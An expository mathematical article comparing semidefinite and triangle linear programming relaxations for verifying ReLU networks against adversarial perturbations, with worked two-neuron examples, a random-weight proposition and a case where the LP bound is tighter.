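# When semidefinite relaxations of ReLU networks are tighter than linear programming relaxations

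## The verification problem and the two relaxations

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network is feedforward if values move only from input to output and never loop back. With x⁰ for the input, and Wⁱ and bⁱ for the weights and biases, a network with L hidden layers computes

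xⁱ = ReLU(Wⁱ⁻¹xⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ⁻¹) for i = 1, …, L,

and its output is a linear function of xᴸ plus a constant. A single ReLU inside a layer is a neuron. For one neuron taken alone, x denotes the number that enters it and z the number that leaves it, so that z = max(x, 0).

Many of these networks are classifiers, which compute a score for each class and pick the class with the highest score. Small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can change that choice, and researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. An attack algorithm can find some of them. But Zhang (2020) points out in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that a failed attack does not prove that none exist, because a stronger attack may succeed. Verification instead seeks a proof that covers every input in a given set.

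Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, consider an attacker who can change each coordinate of a clean input, whose true class is known, by at most ε. These changes are called ℓ∞ perturbations, and the permitted inputs form a box. (Under ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the Euclidean length of the change, they form a ball.) For each wrong class, the worst-case margin is the largest value over the box of the wrong class's score minus the true class's score. If this margin is negative for every wrong class, no input in the box is misclassified. A certificate of robustness consists of a proven negative upper bound on the margin for each wrong class, so a classifier of handwritten digits, which has ten classes, needs nine bounds per image.

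In general, the verification problem is to find the largest value of a linear function of the network's output over a given input set. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, note that besides classification, this form covers upper and lower limits on a single output, such as a control signal that must stay in a safe range. Some researchers minimise the true class's score minus a wrong class's and check that the minimum is positive, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

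### Why the exact problem is hard

Each ReLU has two phases, one in which it returns zero and one in which it passes its input through. Once every phase is fixed, the network is a linear function and the problem becomes a linear program (LP), which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Solvers handle LPs quickly. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built an exact verifier on this reduction to LPs. The difficulty is the number of phase patterns, which can reach 1,048,576 for twenty neurons that can each take either phase.

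No known method avoids this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-hard: a fast algorithm for all instances would yield fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have resisted them for decades. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves this for networks with ReLU layers. One hidden layer is already enough, and Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a short example. Take a graph, with one input between 0 and 1 for each vertex, and for each edge between vertices i and j place two neurons whose outputs sum to

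ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The network's output is the total over all edges. It is convex in each input, so moving an input to the better of 0 and 1 never lowers the total, and the maximum is therefore reached with every input at 0 or 1. At such a point, the output is the number of edges that join a 0 to a 1. The largest output is thus the largest number of edges that any division of the vertices into two groups can cut. Finding this number is the MaxCut problem, a standard NP-hard problem. For three mutually connected vertices, the network has six neurons and its maximum output is 2.

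Hard examples do not depend on finely tuned weights. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even after small random noise is added to every weight and bias. The theorem concerns the worst starting network, so it leaves open how hard typical trained networks are. In practice, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, report that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for one example on a network with 300 neurons. But Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, describe a mixed-integer method that reaches networks of 100,000 neurons. Its running time, according to Salman and colleagues, depends heavily on how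 the network was trained.

### What a convex relaxation proves

The obstacle is that the graph of a ReLU is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and maximising a linear function over a convex set is usually tractable. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both lie on the ReLU graph, but their midpoint (0, ½) does not, since ReLU(0) = 0. A convex relaxation replaces the set of genuine network executions with a larger convex set that contains all of them. The larger set therefore also contains false solutions, which are combinations of values that no real input produces.

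The bound is still valid, because the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Suppose the true worst-case margin is −1. A relaxation with maximum −0.4 certifies the network, but one with maximum 0.2 does not, although the network is just as safe. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi et al., 2025) calls the verification undetermined in the second case. A relaxation can therefore fail to certify a safe network, but it never certifies an unsafe one. Similarly, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes a procedure that flags every adversarial example but may also flag some harmless inputs. One relaxation is tighter than another if its upper bound is smaller and so closer to the true maximum.

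### The triangle LP

Suppose that the number x entering a neuron always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. On this interval the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with these three corners. Two sides lie along the ReLU itself and give z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x. The third is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l), so that

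z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers introduced the triangle relaxation in 2017. The triangle LP applies it to every neuron, keeps the linear equations between layers and the limits on the input, and maximises the objective subject to these constraints. Salman and colleagues show that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter, because the triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph. However, applying the triangle to every neuron does not necessarily give the tightest convex relaxation of the whole network.

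The triangle is widest at x = 0, where the chord lets z reach −lu/(u − l) although the true output is zero. This excess is ½ for the interval [−1, 1], reached at the midpoint (0, ½) from above, and 2 for [−4, 4]. If l ≥ 0, z equals x on the whole interval, and if u ≤ 0, z equals 0. A neuron in either case is called stable, and a relaxation can treat it exactly as a linear function. Azuma and colleagues call stable neurons "determined" and the others "undecided". All the looseness of the triangle LP comes from unstable neurons, and each contributes more as its interval grows.

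Much therefore depends on the layer bounds l and u, the lower and upper limits on the values at each layer, which a verifier computes beforehand and adds as constraints. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic. Starting from the input box, it finds u for each neuron by combining every positive weight with the upper limit of its input and every negative weight with the lower limit, then does the reverse to find l. This ignores any relation between the inputs. For example, let a single input t range over [−1, 1], let z₁ = ReLU(t) and z₂ = ReLU(−t), and let a neuron in the second layer receive z₁ + z₂ − 1.5. Interval arithmetic places z₁ and z₂ separately in [0, 1] and the second-layer value in [−1.5, 0.5], so the neuron appears unstable. But z₁ + z₂ = |t|, which is at most 1, so the neuron is always off.

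The triangle LP detects this because its chords give z₁ ≤ (t + 1)/2 and z₂ ≤ (1 − t)/2, which sum to at most 1, so the upper limit falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Ehlers used LPs this way, minimising and maximising each neuron's value in turn, and repeated the process because every improved bound narrows the triangles and can improve the next. This requires two LPs per neuron, and Salman and colleagues observe that practical networks can have millions of neurons. Wong and Kolter avoid an LP solver. They compute valid bounds layer by layer from a feasible solution of the dual problem (a companion LP whose every feasible solution bounds the original), using a modified backward pass through the network. Ueda and colleagues use α-CROWN, a later, fast method that propagates linear bounds through the layers.

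### The plain SDP

A semidefinite program (SDP) also maximises a linear function under linear constraints, but its variables are the entries of a symmetric matrix P, and P must be positive semidefinite, meaning that aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a. The SDP of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang was the first to handle ReLU networks of any depth; an earlier semidefinite bound by the same three researchers applied only to one hidden layer. Its construction starts from the observation that z = max(x, 0) holds exactly when

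z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z(z − x) = 0.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or x, and the two inequalities then select the larger. The limits on the input become quadratic as well. A number lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which after multiplying out is

x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The verification problem now has a linear objective and linear and quadratic constraints, but nothing has been relaxed yet, so it is as hard as before.

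The next step turns every product into a variable of its own. For a single neuron, collect the constant 1 and the two variables in the vector (1, x, z) and multiply it by its own transpose. The result is a matrix of all products:

| | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | x | z |
| **x** | x | x² | xz |
| **z** | z | xz | z² |

Write P[x], P[x²], P[xz] and so on for its entries. In these entries every constraint is linear. The ReLU equation reads P[z²] = P[xz], and the interval constraint reads P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu. What is left of the original difficulty is the requirement that the entries really be products, for instance that P[xz] equal P[x] times P[z]. A matrix with a 1 in its top left corner has this property exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank condition is not convex. Raghunathan and colleagues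 drop it and keep the rest, which leaves

maximise P[z] subject to P[z] ≥ 0, P[z] ≥ P[x], P[z²] = P[xz], P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu, P[1] = 1, P positive semidefinite.

Every actual execution of the network still satisfies these constraints, so the maximum is a valid upper bound. Without the rank condition, P[x²] no longer has to equal the square of P[x], and the linear constraint l ≤ P[x] ≤ u alone would let P[x²] grow without limit. The quadratic form of the interval constraint bounds P[x²]. It also implies the linear constraint, because positive semidefiniteness makes P[x²] at least as large as the square of P[x].

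For a whole network, the vector contains the constant 1, all inputs and all activations of all hidden layers, and a single matrix contains the product of every pair of its entries. Each layer has ReLU constraints, with the weighted sum from the layer below in place of x, and interval constraints, with layer bounds on the activations. The plain SDP is this construction without the chord of the triangle LP. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, for which the SDP matrix has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. A triangle LP for the same network needs only 1,134 variables, one for each input and activation. Ueda and colleagues reduce the size of the matrix somewhat by first removing neurons that the layer bounds prove inactive.

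### Gram vectors and the rank-one condition

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors, called its Gram vectors. One neuron has three Gram vectors: **e** for the constant 1, **x** for the input and **z** for the output. Since P[1] = 1, **e** has length one. The SDP's value for the input, x, is the inner product of **x** and **e**, which is the coordinate of **x** along **e**, and likewise for z and **z**. P[x²] is the squared length of **x**, and P[xz] is the inner product of **x** and **z**. The ReLU equation then requires **z** to be perpendicular to **z** − **x**.

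The rank of P equals the dimension of the space that the Gram vectors span, so P has rank one exactly when they all lie on one line. One of these vectors is the unit vector **e**, so the others are then multiples of it, with **x** = x**e** and **z** = z**e** for some numbers x and z. Inner products reduce to ordinary products of these numbers, so x and z satisfy the three ReLU constraints, which means z = max(x, 0) at every neuron. The solution therefore consists of the values the network computes on an actual input. The network attains the bound at that input, so the bound is exact.

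False solutions arise when vectors lean away from **e**. Split each vector into its part along **e** and a perpendicular part, **x** = x**e** + **x′** and **z** = z**e** + **z′**. The ReLU equation becomes

z(z − x) = **z′** · (**x′** − **z′**).

For a true ReLU the left side is zero, but the SDP allows it to be nonzero as long as the perpendicular parts balance it. For example, with the interval [−1, 1], take **e** = (1, 0), **x** = (0, 1) and **z** = (½, ½), so the input is x = 0 and the output is z = ½. The squared length of **x** is 1, the most the interval constraint allows, and the squared length of **z** and its inner product with **x** are both ½, as the ReLU equation requires. This is again the midpoint (0, ½). The plain SDP cannot exclude it, because the set of pairs (x, z) that an SDP allows is convex and contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1).

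Zhang writes the ReLU constraint as z(z − x) ≤ 0 instead of z(z − x) = 0. For real numbers the two forms are equivalent, because z and z − x are both nonnegative and so their product cannot be negative. With one hidden layer, the two SDPs also give the same bound. If the squared length of **z** is smaller than its inner product with **x**, one can add to **z** a component perpendicular to all the other vectors until the two are equal, without changing the objective or any other constraint. With more layers this argument can fail, because the interval constraints there limit the length of **z**.

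### What a comparison of the two depends on

Whether an SDP relaxation is tighter than an LP relaxation depends on the layer bounds each one uses, whether the SDP also includes the chord constraint, and whether the LP relaxes neurons individually or jointly.

Both relaxations take l and u as given, so a triangle LP with α-CROWN bounds may treat as stable many neurons that an SDP with interval arithmetic bounds has to relax. Raghunathan and colleagues gave both relaxations interval bounds from the same procedure on their deepest network, so the difference they measured there comes from the relaxations. Without the interval constraints at the hidden layers, their SDP left more than 90% of the test images uncertified.

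The chord is linear in P[x] and P[z], so a verifier can add it to the SDP, as later researchers did. With the same layer bounds, the enlarged SDP contains every constraint of the triangle LP, so it is never looser. The plain SDP has no such guarantee. For a single neuron, it cannot be tighter than the triangle, which is already the convex hull. Any advantage it has must therefore come from how the matrix couples several neurons.

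An LP can also constrain several neurons jointly. The framework of Salman and colleagues covers relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. It excludes both SDPs and the joint linear relaxations that Anderson and colleagues mention as a way past its limits. A proof that an SDP is tighter than the triangle LP therefore doesn't establish how the SDP compares with an LP that has joint constraints.

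## How the semidefinite constraint couples neurons (2018)

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the plain SDP gains its advantage over the triangle LP once there are two neurons, because it can "reason jointly" about their activations. The triangle LP limits each output separately, whereas the SDP requires one matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that does not separate into one condition per neuron. How much tighter this makes the bound can be calculated geometrically using the Gram vectors. The calculation can be done by hand for two neurons and extends to random networks of any width.

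### The sphere behind each neuron

The points **z** that are perpendicular to **z** − **x**, as the ReLU equation requires, form the sphere whose diameter is the vector **x**, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. Completing the square gives the same result:

|**z** − **x**/2|² = |**x**|²/4,

where |**x**| is the length of **x**. The centre of the sphere is **x**/2 and its radius is |**x**|/2. The SDP's output, **z** · **e**, is largest at the sphere's highest point in the direction of **e**, one radius above the centre. Therefore

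**z** · **e** ≤ (**x** · **e** + |**x**|)/2.

The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x cut off the lower part of the sphere but never this top point, since |**x**| is at least as large as both **x** · **e** and −**x** · **e**. In the variant with z(z − x) ≤ 0, **z** may also lie inside the sphere. The allowed region, which Zhang describes as a spherical cap, then has the same top point.

A ReLU's output is max(x, 0) = (x + |x|)/2. The SDP's upper limit replaces |x| with the length of the vector **x**, so it is exact only when **x** lies along **e**. For example, if **x** · **e** = ½ and **x** has length ½, then **x** points along **e** and the limit is exactly ½. If **x** instead has length 1, it makes an angle of 60 degrees with **e** and the limit rises to ¾. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that the relaxation loosens as **x** leans away from **e**, and that any constraint that keeps P[x²],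 the squared length of **x**, small will tighten it.

The interval constraint confines **x** to a ball with centre ½(l + u)**e** and radius (u − l)/2. For an interval from −c to c, the ball is centred at the origin, so |**x**| ≤ c and the upper limit on the output is (x + c)/2. This is also the chord of the triangle in the LP relaxation, so a single neuron with a symmetric interval has the same upper limit in both relaxations. With several neurons, the lengths of their input vectors depend on one another, and only the SDP represents that dependence.

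### Two neurons that share their inputs

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. Let both inputs range over [−1, 1], let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the numbers that enter the neurons, and maximise z₁ + z₂ with z₁ = ReLU(y₁) and z₂ = ReLU(y₂). Since y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, the formula for the ReLU gives

z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + (|y₁| + |y₂|)/2.

The term x₁ is at most 1, and the rest depends on how large |y₁| and |y₂| can be together.

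For real inputs, |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so the sum is at most 2. The network's true maximum is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, which it reaches whenever x₁ = 1. For example, each neuron outputs 1 at the input (1, 0).

The triangle LP uses the range [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, which gives the chords z₁ ≤ (y₁ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (y₂ + 2)/2. Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. At the input (1, 0), the LP allows both outputs to equal 3/2, so its value is exactly 3. The bound x₁ + 2 is the formula above with |y₁| and |y₂| both replaced by 2. No input makes both absolute values 2, because |y₁| = 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = ±1, and then y₂ = 0.

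In the SDP the inputs become vectors **x₁** and **x₂**, and the interval constraints say that neither is longer than 1. Applying the sphere limit to each neuron and adding the results gives

**z₁** · **e** + **z₂** · **e** ≤ **x₁** · **e** + (|**x₁** + **x₂**| + |**x₁** − **x₂**|)/2.

When the two lengths are squared and added, the products of **x₁** with **x₂** cancel, which leaves

|**x₁** + **x₂**|² + |**x₁** − **x₂**|² = 2|**x₁**|² + 2|**x₂**|² ≤ 4.

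This inequality couples the two neurons, because either vector can have length 2 only if the other has length 0. The squares of the two lengths add up to at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2, with equality when both are √2. The SDP's value is therefore at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

Two-dimensional vectors attain this value. Let **e** = (1, 0), **x₁** = (1, 0) and **x₂** = (0, 1), so the inputs to the two neurons are **x₁** + **x₂** = (1, 1) and **x₁** − **x₂** = (1, −1). Let **z₁** = ((1 + √2)/2, ½) and **z₂** = ((1 + √2)/2, −½). The squared length of **z₁** and its inner product with (1, 1) are both 1 + √2/2 ≈ 1.707, so **z₁** satisfies the ReLU equation. By symmetry, so does **z₂**. Each output is the first coordinate of its vector, about 1.207.

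| Problem | Limit on the sizes of y₁ and y₂ | Largest sum of the sizes | Maximum of z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | sum at most 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain SDP | sum of squares at most 4 | 2√2 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 |
| Triangle LP | each at most 2 | 4 | 3 |

The pairs (y₁, y₂) that real inputs produce fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The SDP in effect replaces this diamond with the disc of radius 2 around it, and the LP replaces it with the square around that disc.

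The SDP's false solution has the same input as the LP's, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but its entry P[x₂²] is 1. Choosing x₂ = 1 or x₂ = −1 with equal probability gives the same input entries. The network outputs 2 in both cases, so no average over real executions yields 2.414. The SDP uses only averages of products of pairs of variables, which is too little information to force the correct output here.

### Possible outputs at a fixed input

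The difference also appears when the input is fixed and only the outputs vary. Raghunathan and colleagues plot the allowed pairs (z₁, z₂) at x₁ = x₂ = ½, where y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0 and the network computes (1, 0). The LP constrains each output separately, so its allowed pairs form a rectangle, with z₁ from 1 to 3/2 and z₂ from 0 to 1.

For the SDP, the sphere limits read 2z₁ − 1 ≤ |**x₁** + **x₂**| and 2z₂ ≤ |**x₁** − **x₂**|. Squaring both and inserting the coupling inequality gives

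(z₁ − ½)² + z₂² ≤ 1.

Together with z₁ ≥ 1 and z₂ ≥ 0, this describes part of a disc centred at (½, 0). Every pair (z₁, z₂) in this region occurs, because the angle between the parts of **x₁** and **x₂** perpendicular to **e** determines how the total of 4 divides between the two neurons. The region contains the points (3/2, 0) and (1, 0.866) but not the rectangle's far corner (3/2, 1), and it covers about three fifths of the rectangle's area. At this input, the true value of z₁ + z₂ is 1, while its maximum is 2.5 under the LP and about 1.914 under the SDP.

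At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the LP allows z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1. In the SDP, z₁ can equal 2 only if **x₁** + **x₂** has length 2. This makes **x₁** − **x₂** the zero vector, so z₂ is zero, as in the real network.

### Stronger linear programs on the same example

The triangle LP does badly here partly because it keeps only the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂ when it relaxes the two neurons. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) still relax one neuron at a time, but they take the convex hull over all of the neuron's separate inputs in their box. The resulting inequalities include z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which is exact. The SDP's false solution, with x₂ = 0 and both outputs equal to 1.207, violates both inequalities. In the worst case the number of these inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but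 an algorithm can find the most violated one in linear time.

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) relaxes small groups of neurons jointly, and its running example contains the same two neurons. The joint constraint is 2z₁ + 2z₂ − y₁ − y₂ ≤ 2, which is equivalent to z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and again bounds z₁ + z₂ by 2. The paper verifies the output z₁ + 2z₂, whose true maximum is 4. The triangle LP gives a bound of 5, and adding the joint constraint lowers it to 4. The sphere calculation puts the plain SDP bound at about 4.14, so the plain SDP would fail to prove the property that Singh and colleagues prove with a linear constraint.

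For two neurons, the plain SDP falls between the triangle LP and linear programs that use more information. The latter add inequalities for chosen neurons or groups of neurons, whereas the SDP couples all neurons at once through one matrix constraint. This difference becomes large in wide networks.

### Random weights: Proposition 1

Proposition 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues concerns a network with d inputs, each in [−1, 1], and one hidden layer of m neurons without biases. A fair coin toss sets each entry of the weight matrix W to +1 or −1, independently of the others. The objective is the sum of all m outputs. The proposition states that

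- the triangle LP's value is at least md/2, for every outcome of the coin tosses;
- the SDP's value is at most γ(m√d + d√m), with probability at least 1 − exp(−(m + d)), where γ is a constant that does not depend on m or d.

The single point x = 0 is enough for the LP half of the argument. The value yᵢ entering neuron i is a sum of d inputs, each with a plus or minus sign, so it ranges over [−d, d]. At x = 0 every yᵢ is 0, but the chord allows each output to be d/2 instead of its true value, 0. The m outputs can therefore sum to md/2.

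Here the stronger one-neuron relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues does not help. If each input takes the sign of its weight in neuron i, the neuron outputs d, and at the opposite input it outputs 0. The midpoint of these two points is x = 0 with output d/2. Every convex relaxation of the neuron contains this midpoint, so a convex relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows all m outputs to be d/2 at once.

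The half about the SDP follows from a bound that Raghunathan and colleagues call Lemma 1. It holds for any weight matrix W and any vector c of output weights:

SDP value ≤ √d · ‖W‖ · ‖c‖.

Here ‖c‖ is the Euclidean length of c, and ‖W‖ is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which multiplication by W can lengthen a vector. Raghunathan and colleagues prove the lemma with inequalities for matrix norms. Written with Gram vectors, the same proof has three steps.

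1. Write **yᵢ** for the vector that enters neuron i, which is the sum over j of Wᵢⱼ**xⱼ**, and let S be the sum of the squared lengths of all the **zᵢ**. By the ReLU equation, |**zᵢ**|² = **zᵢ** · **yᵢ**. Summing over the neurons and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (an inner product is at most the product of the lengths) shows that S is at most √S times the square root of the sum of the |**yᵢ**|². Dividing by √S and squaring gives S ≤ ∑|**yᵢ**|².
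2. Fix one coordinate of the Gram vectors. The values that **x₁**, …, **x_d** take in this coordinate form an ordinary list of d numbers, and W turns it into the corresponding list for the **yᵢ**, which is at most ‖W‖ times as long. Summing the squares over all coordinates gives ∑|**yᵢ**|² ≤ ‖W‖² ∑|**xⱼ**|², and this is at most ‖W‖²d because each **xⱼ** has length at most 1.
3. The objective is the sum of cᵢ times **zᵢ** · **e**. By Cauchy–Schwarz it is at most ‖c‖ times the square root of ∑(**zᵢ** · **e**)², and this last sum is at most S. Together with the other two steps, this gives ‖c‖ · ‖W‖ · √d.

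Step 2 generalizes the coupling inequality from the two-neuron example. In that example, W multiplies every vector's length by √2, so the sum of squares is at most 2 · 2 = 4. The lemma's bound for the example is √2 · √2 · √2 ≈ 2.828, which is above the SDP's value of 2.414 but below the LP's value of 3.

It remains to bound ‖W‖. An m × d matrix with entries ±1 can have an operator norm as large as √(md), which happens when all its rows are equal. A random one comes nowhere near that, because its rows point in many different directions. For this step Raghunathan and colleagues cite Vershynin (2010), *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*. His theorem bounds the norm by √m + C√d + t, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−c′t²), where C and c′ are constants. Choosing t as a suitable multiple of √(m + d) gives a constant times √m + √d, and the probability of failure falls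 below exp(−(m + d)). Since ‖c‖ = √m for the sum of all outputs, Lemma 1 yields a constant times

√d · √m · (√m + √d) = m√d + d√m,

which completes the proof.

The LP bound thus exceeds the SDP bound by a factor of at least a constant times √(md)/(√m + √d), which grows like the square root of the smaller of m and d. The factor guaranteed by the proposition therefore grows without limit only if both dimensions do. With ten inputs, for instance, it stays below a fixed value however many hidden neurons the network has.

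A slightly sharper calculation shows where the saving comes from. Let A be the sum of the absolute values of the column sums of W. Adding up the chords gives the LP's value exactly, and applying the sphere limit to every neuron, followed by step 2, bounds the SDP:

LP value = (A + md)/2,

SDP value ≤ (A + √(md) · ‖W‖)/2.

In the two-neuron example, A = 2, and the formulas give 3 for the triangle LP and 1 + √2 for the SDP. The SDP is never looser than the triangle LP in this setting, because ‖W‖ is at most √(md) for a matrix with ±1 entries. The two bounds are equal when all rows of W agree up to sign, since every neuron then depends on the same combination of the inputs and the triangle LP is already exact.

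### How close the SDP comes to the true maximum

Proposition 1 compares two upper bounds but does not relate either to the true maximum. Two particular inputs show that the true maximum is not far below both bounds.

If the input's coordinates are independent random signs, every yᵢ is a sum of d random signs. By Khintchine's inequality, a standard result on such sums, the average of |yᵢ| is at least √(d/2). Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average of ReLU(yᵢ) is half the average of |yᵢ|, or at least √(d/8). The average total over all m neurons is therefore at least m√(d/8) ≈ 0.35 m√d, and for every matrix of signs, some input must reach at least the average.

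The other input is x = sign(Wᵀ1), where 1 is the vector of ones, so each xⱼ is the sign of the sum of column j of W. Since ReLU(yᵢ) ≥ yᵢ, the total output is at least the sum of the yᵢ, which equals A at this input. For random W, each column sum is a sum of m random signs, so A is on average at least d√(m/2) ≈ 0.71 d√m. Since the d columns are independent, A stays close to its average when d is large.

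The true maximum is at least as large as each total, and so at least half their sum. With high probability it is therefore at least a constant times m√d + d√m, which is also the order of the SDP's upper bound. Raghunathan and colleagues state that the SDP's value has exactly this order. Their proposition gives the upper bound, and the lower bound follows because the SDP's value is never below the true maximum.

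For large random matrices ‖W‖ is close to √m + √d, and each column sum has an average absolute value of about 0.8√m. With these approximations, and a normal approximation for the total at x = sign(Wᵀ1), networks with as many hidden neurons as inputs have roughly these values:

| | m = d = 100 | m = d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output total at x = sign(Wᵀ1) | 920 | 920,000 |
| Upper limit on the SDP's value | 1,400 | 1,400,000 |
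| Triangle LP's value | 5,400 | 50,400,000 |

The true maximum lies between the values in the first two rows, so the SDP overestimates it by a factor of at most about 1.5 at both sizes. The LP overestimates it by a factor of at least 3.9 at the smaller size and at least 36 at the larger.

A constant-factor bound holds for every matrix, not only random ones. Grothendieck's inequality concerns choosing signs uᵢ and xⱼ to maximise the sum of all terms Wᵢⱼuᵢxⱼ. It guarantees that replacing the signs with unit vectors, and their products with inner products, raises the maximum by at most a fixed factor G, whatever the matrix and its size. The exact value of G is unknown but is below 1.783. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) uses the inequality to limit the error of a related SDP. In the present setting, the inequality implies that the largest total length ∑|**yᵢ**|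 in the SDP is at most G times the largest ∑|yᵢ| over real inputs.

Let T be the true maximum. Evaluating the network at the input sign(Wᵀ1) gives T ≥ A. The inputs x and −x give the same ∑|yᵢ|, and at least one of them has ∑yᵢ ≥ 0, so T is at least half the largest ∑|yᵢ|. Substituting both bounds into the sphere limit gives an SDP value of at most (½ + G)T, which is less than 2.3T. This holds for any weight matrix, provided the network has one hidden layer and no biases, the box is centred at zero, and no output weight is negative.

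The condition on output weights matters for classifiers because a margin is one score minus another, so its output weights usually have both signs. Positive and negative contributions can then cancel, and the true maximum may be much smaller than the quantities in this argument. Lemma 1 holds whatever the signs of the output weights.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, adapt Proposition 1 to networks with Xavier initialisation, which draws random starting weights at a scale set by each layer's width. All weights are random, including the output weights. The number of inputs d and the width of the hidden layers grow in a fixed ratio, and each input can vary by up to ε around zero. The SDP bound then grows at most like ε√d for any fixed number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer without biases, the triangle LP and α-CROWN bounds grow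 at least like εd, so their ratio to the SDP bound again grows at least like √d.

They also measured the gap on networks with three times as many neurons per hidden layer as inputs, with ε = 1. Computing the true maximum was infeasible for the larger networks, so they compared each bound with the best value found by a projected gradient descent attack, which searches locally over the inputs. In almost all cases, α-CROWN's gap was about ten times the SDP's. The SDP's gap grew more slowly than d on randomly initialised networks, but both gaps were much wider after training. The experiment used α-CROWN to represent linear bounds in general, so the ratio does not measure the triangle LP itself.

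All these results concern large input regions. In Proposition 1 the input box is centred at zero and the network has no biases, so every neuron is unstable and its interval is symmetric. Soletskyi and Dalrymple expect linear bounds to be accurate enough when ε is very small, as it often is in tests of adversarial robustness, because few neurons then switch phase. Raghunathan and colleagues' results on trained networks fit this. In a network trained to minimise an LP bound, only 20% of the hidden neurons switched phase for a typical input, and the SDP certified only slightly more images than the LP. In another network 75% switched, and the LP certified almost no images.

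## Cases where the semidefinite bound is equal or looser (2018–2019)

In the examples where the plain SDP gave a smaller bound than the triangle LP, several unstable neurons depended on the same inputs, and each had a symmetric interval. Without these conditions, the SDP bound can equal the LP bound or be looser. Salman and colleagues remarked in 2019 that neither relaxation is always tighter than the other. Networks with one or two neurons are enough to show cases where the LP is tighter.

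### One neuron with an asymmetric interval

Take a single neuron whose input x lies between l and u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u. The sphere behind the neuron limits its output to (x + |**x**|)/2, so the largest output at a given x comes from the longest vector **x** that the interval constraint permits. That constraint reads |**x**|² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Substituting it gives the upper boundary of the plain SDP:

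z ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

The SDP reaches this limit at every x, because the sphere's highest point satisfies all the other constraints.

In the triangle LP the upper boundary is the chord u(x − l)/(u − l). The chord and the SDP's upper boundary both run from z = 0 at x = l to z = u at x = u. If l = −u, they coincide, as the sphere calculation showed. For any other interval, the quantity under the root changes linearly with x, so its square root is strictly concave and the SDP's boundary lies above the chord for l < x < u.

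The size of the bulge has a simple form. Write r for the square root, which moves from −l to u as x moves from l to u. Then

SDP boundary − chord = (r + l)(u − r)/(2(u − l)).

This difference is largest when r is halfway between −l and u, where it equals (u + l)²/(8(u − l)). This maximum is zero for a symmetric interval and grows to u/8 as l approaches 0. Raghunathan and colleagues observe that the LP is tighter than the SDP for a single ReLU in isolation, but the formula shows that this requires an asymmetric interval.

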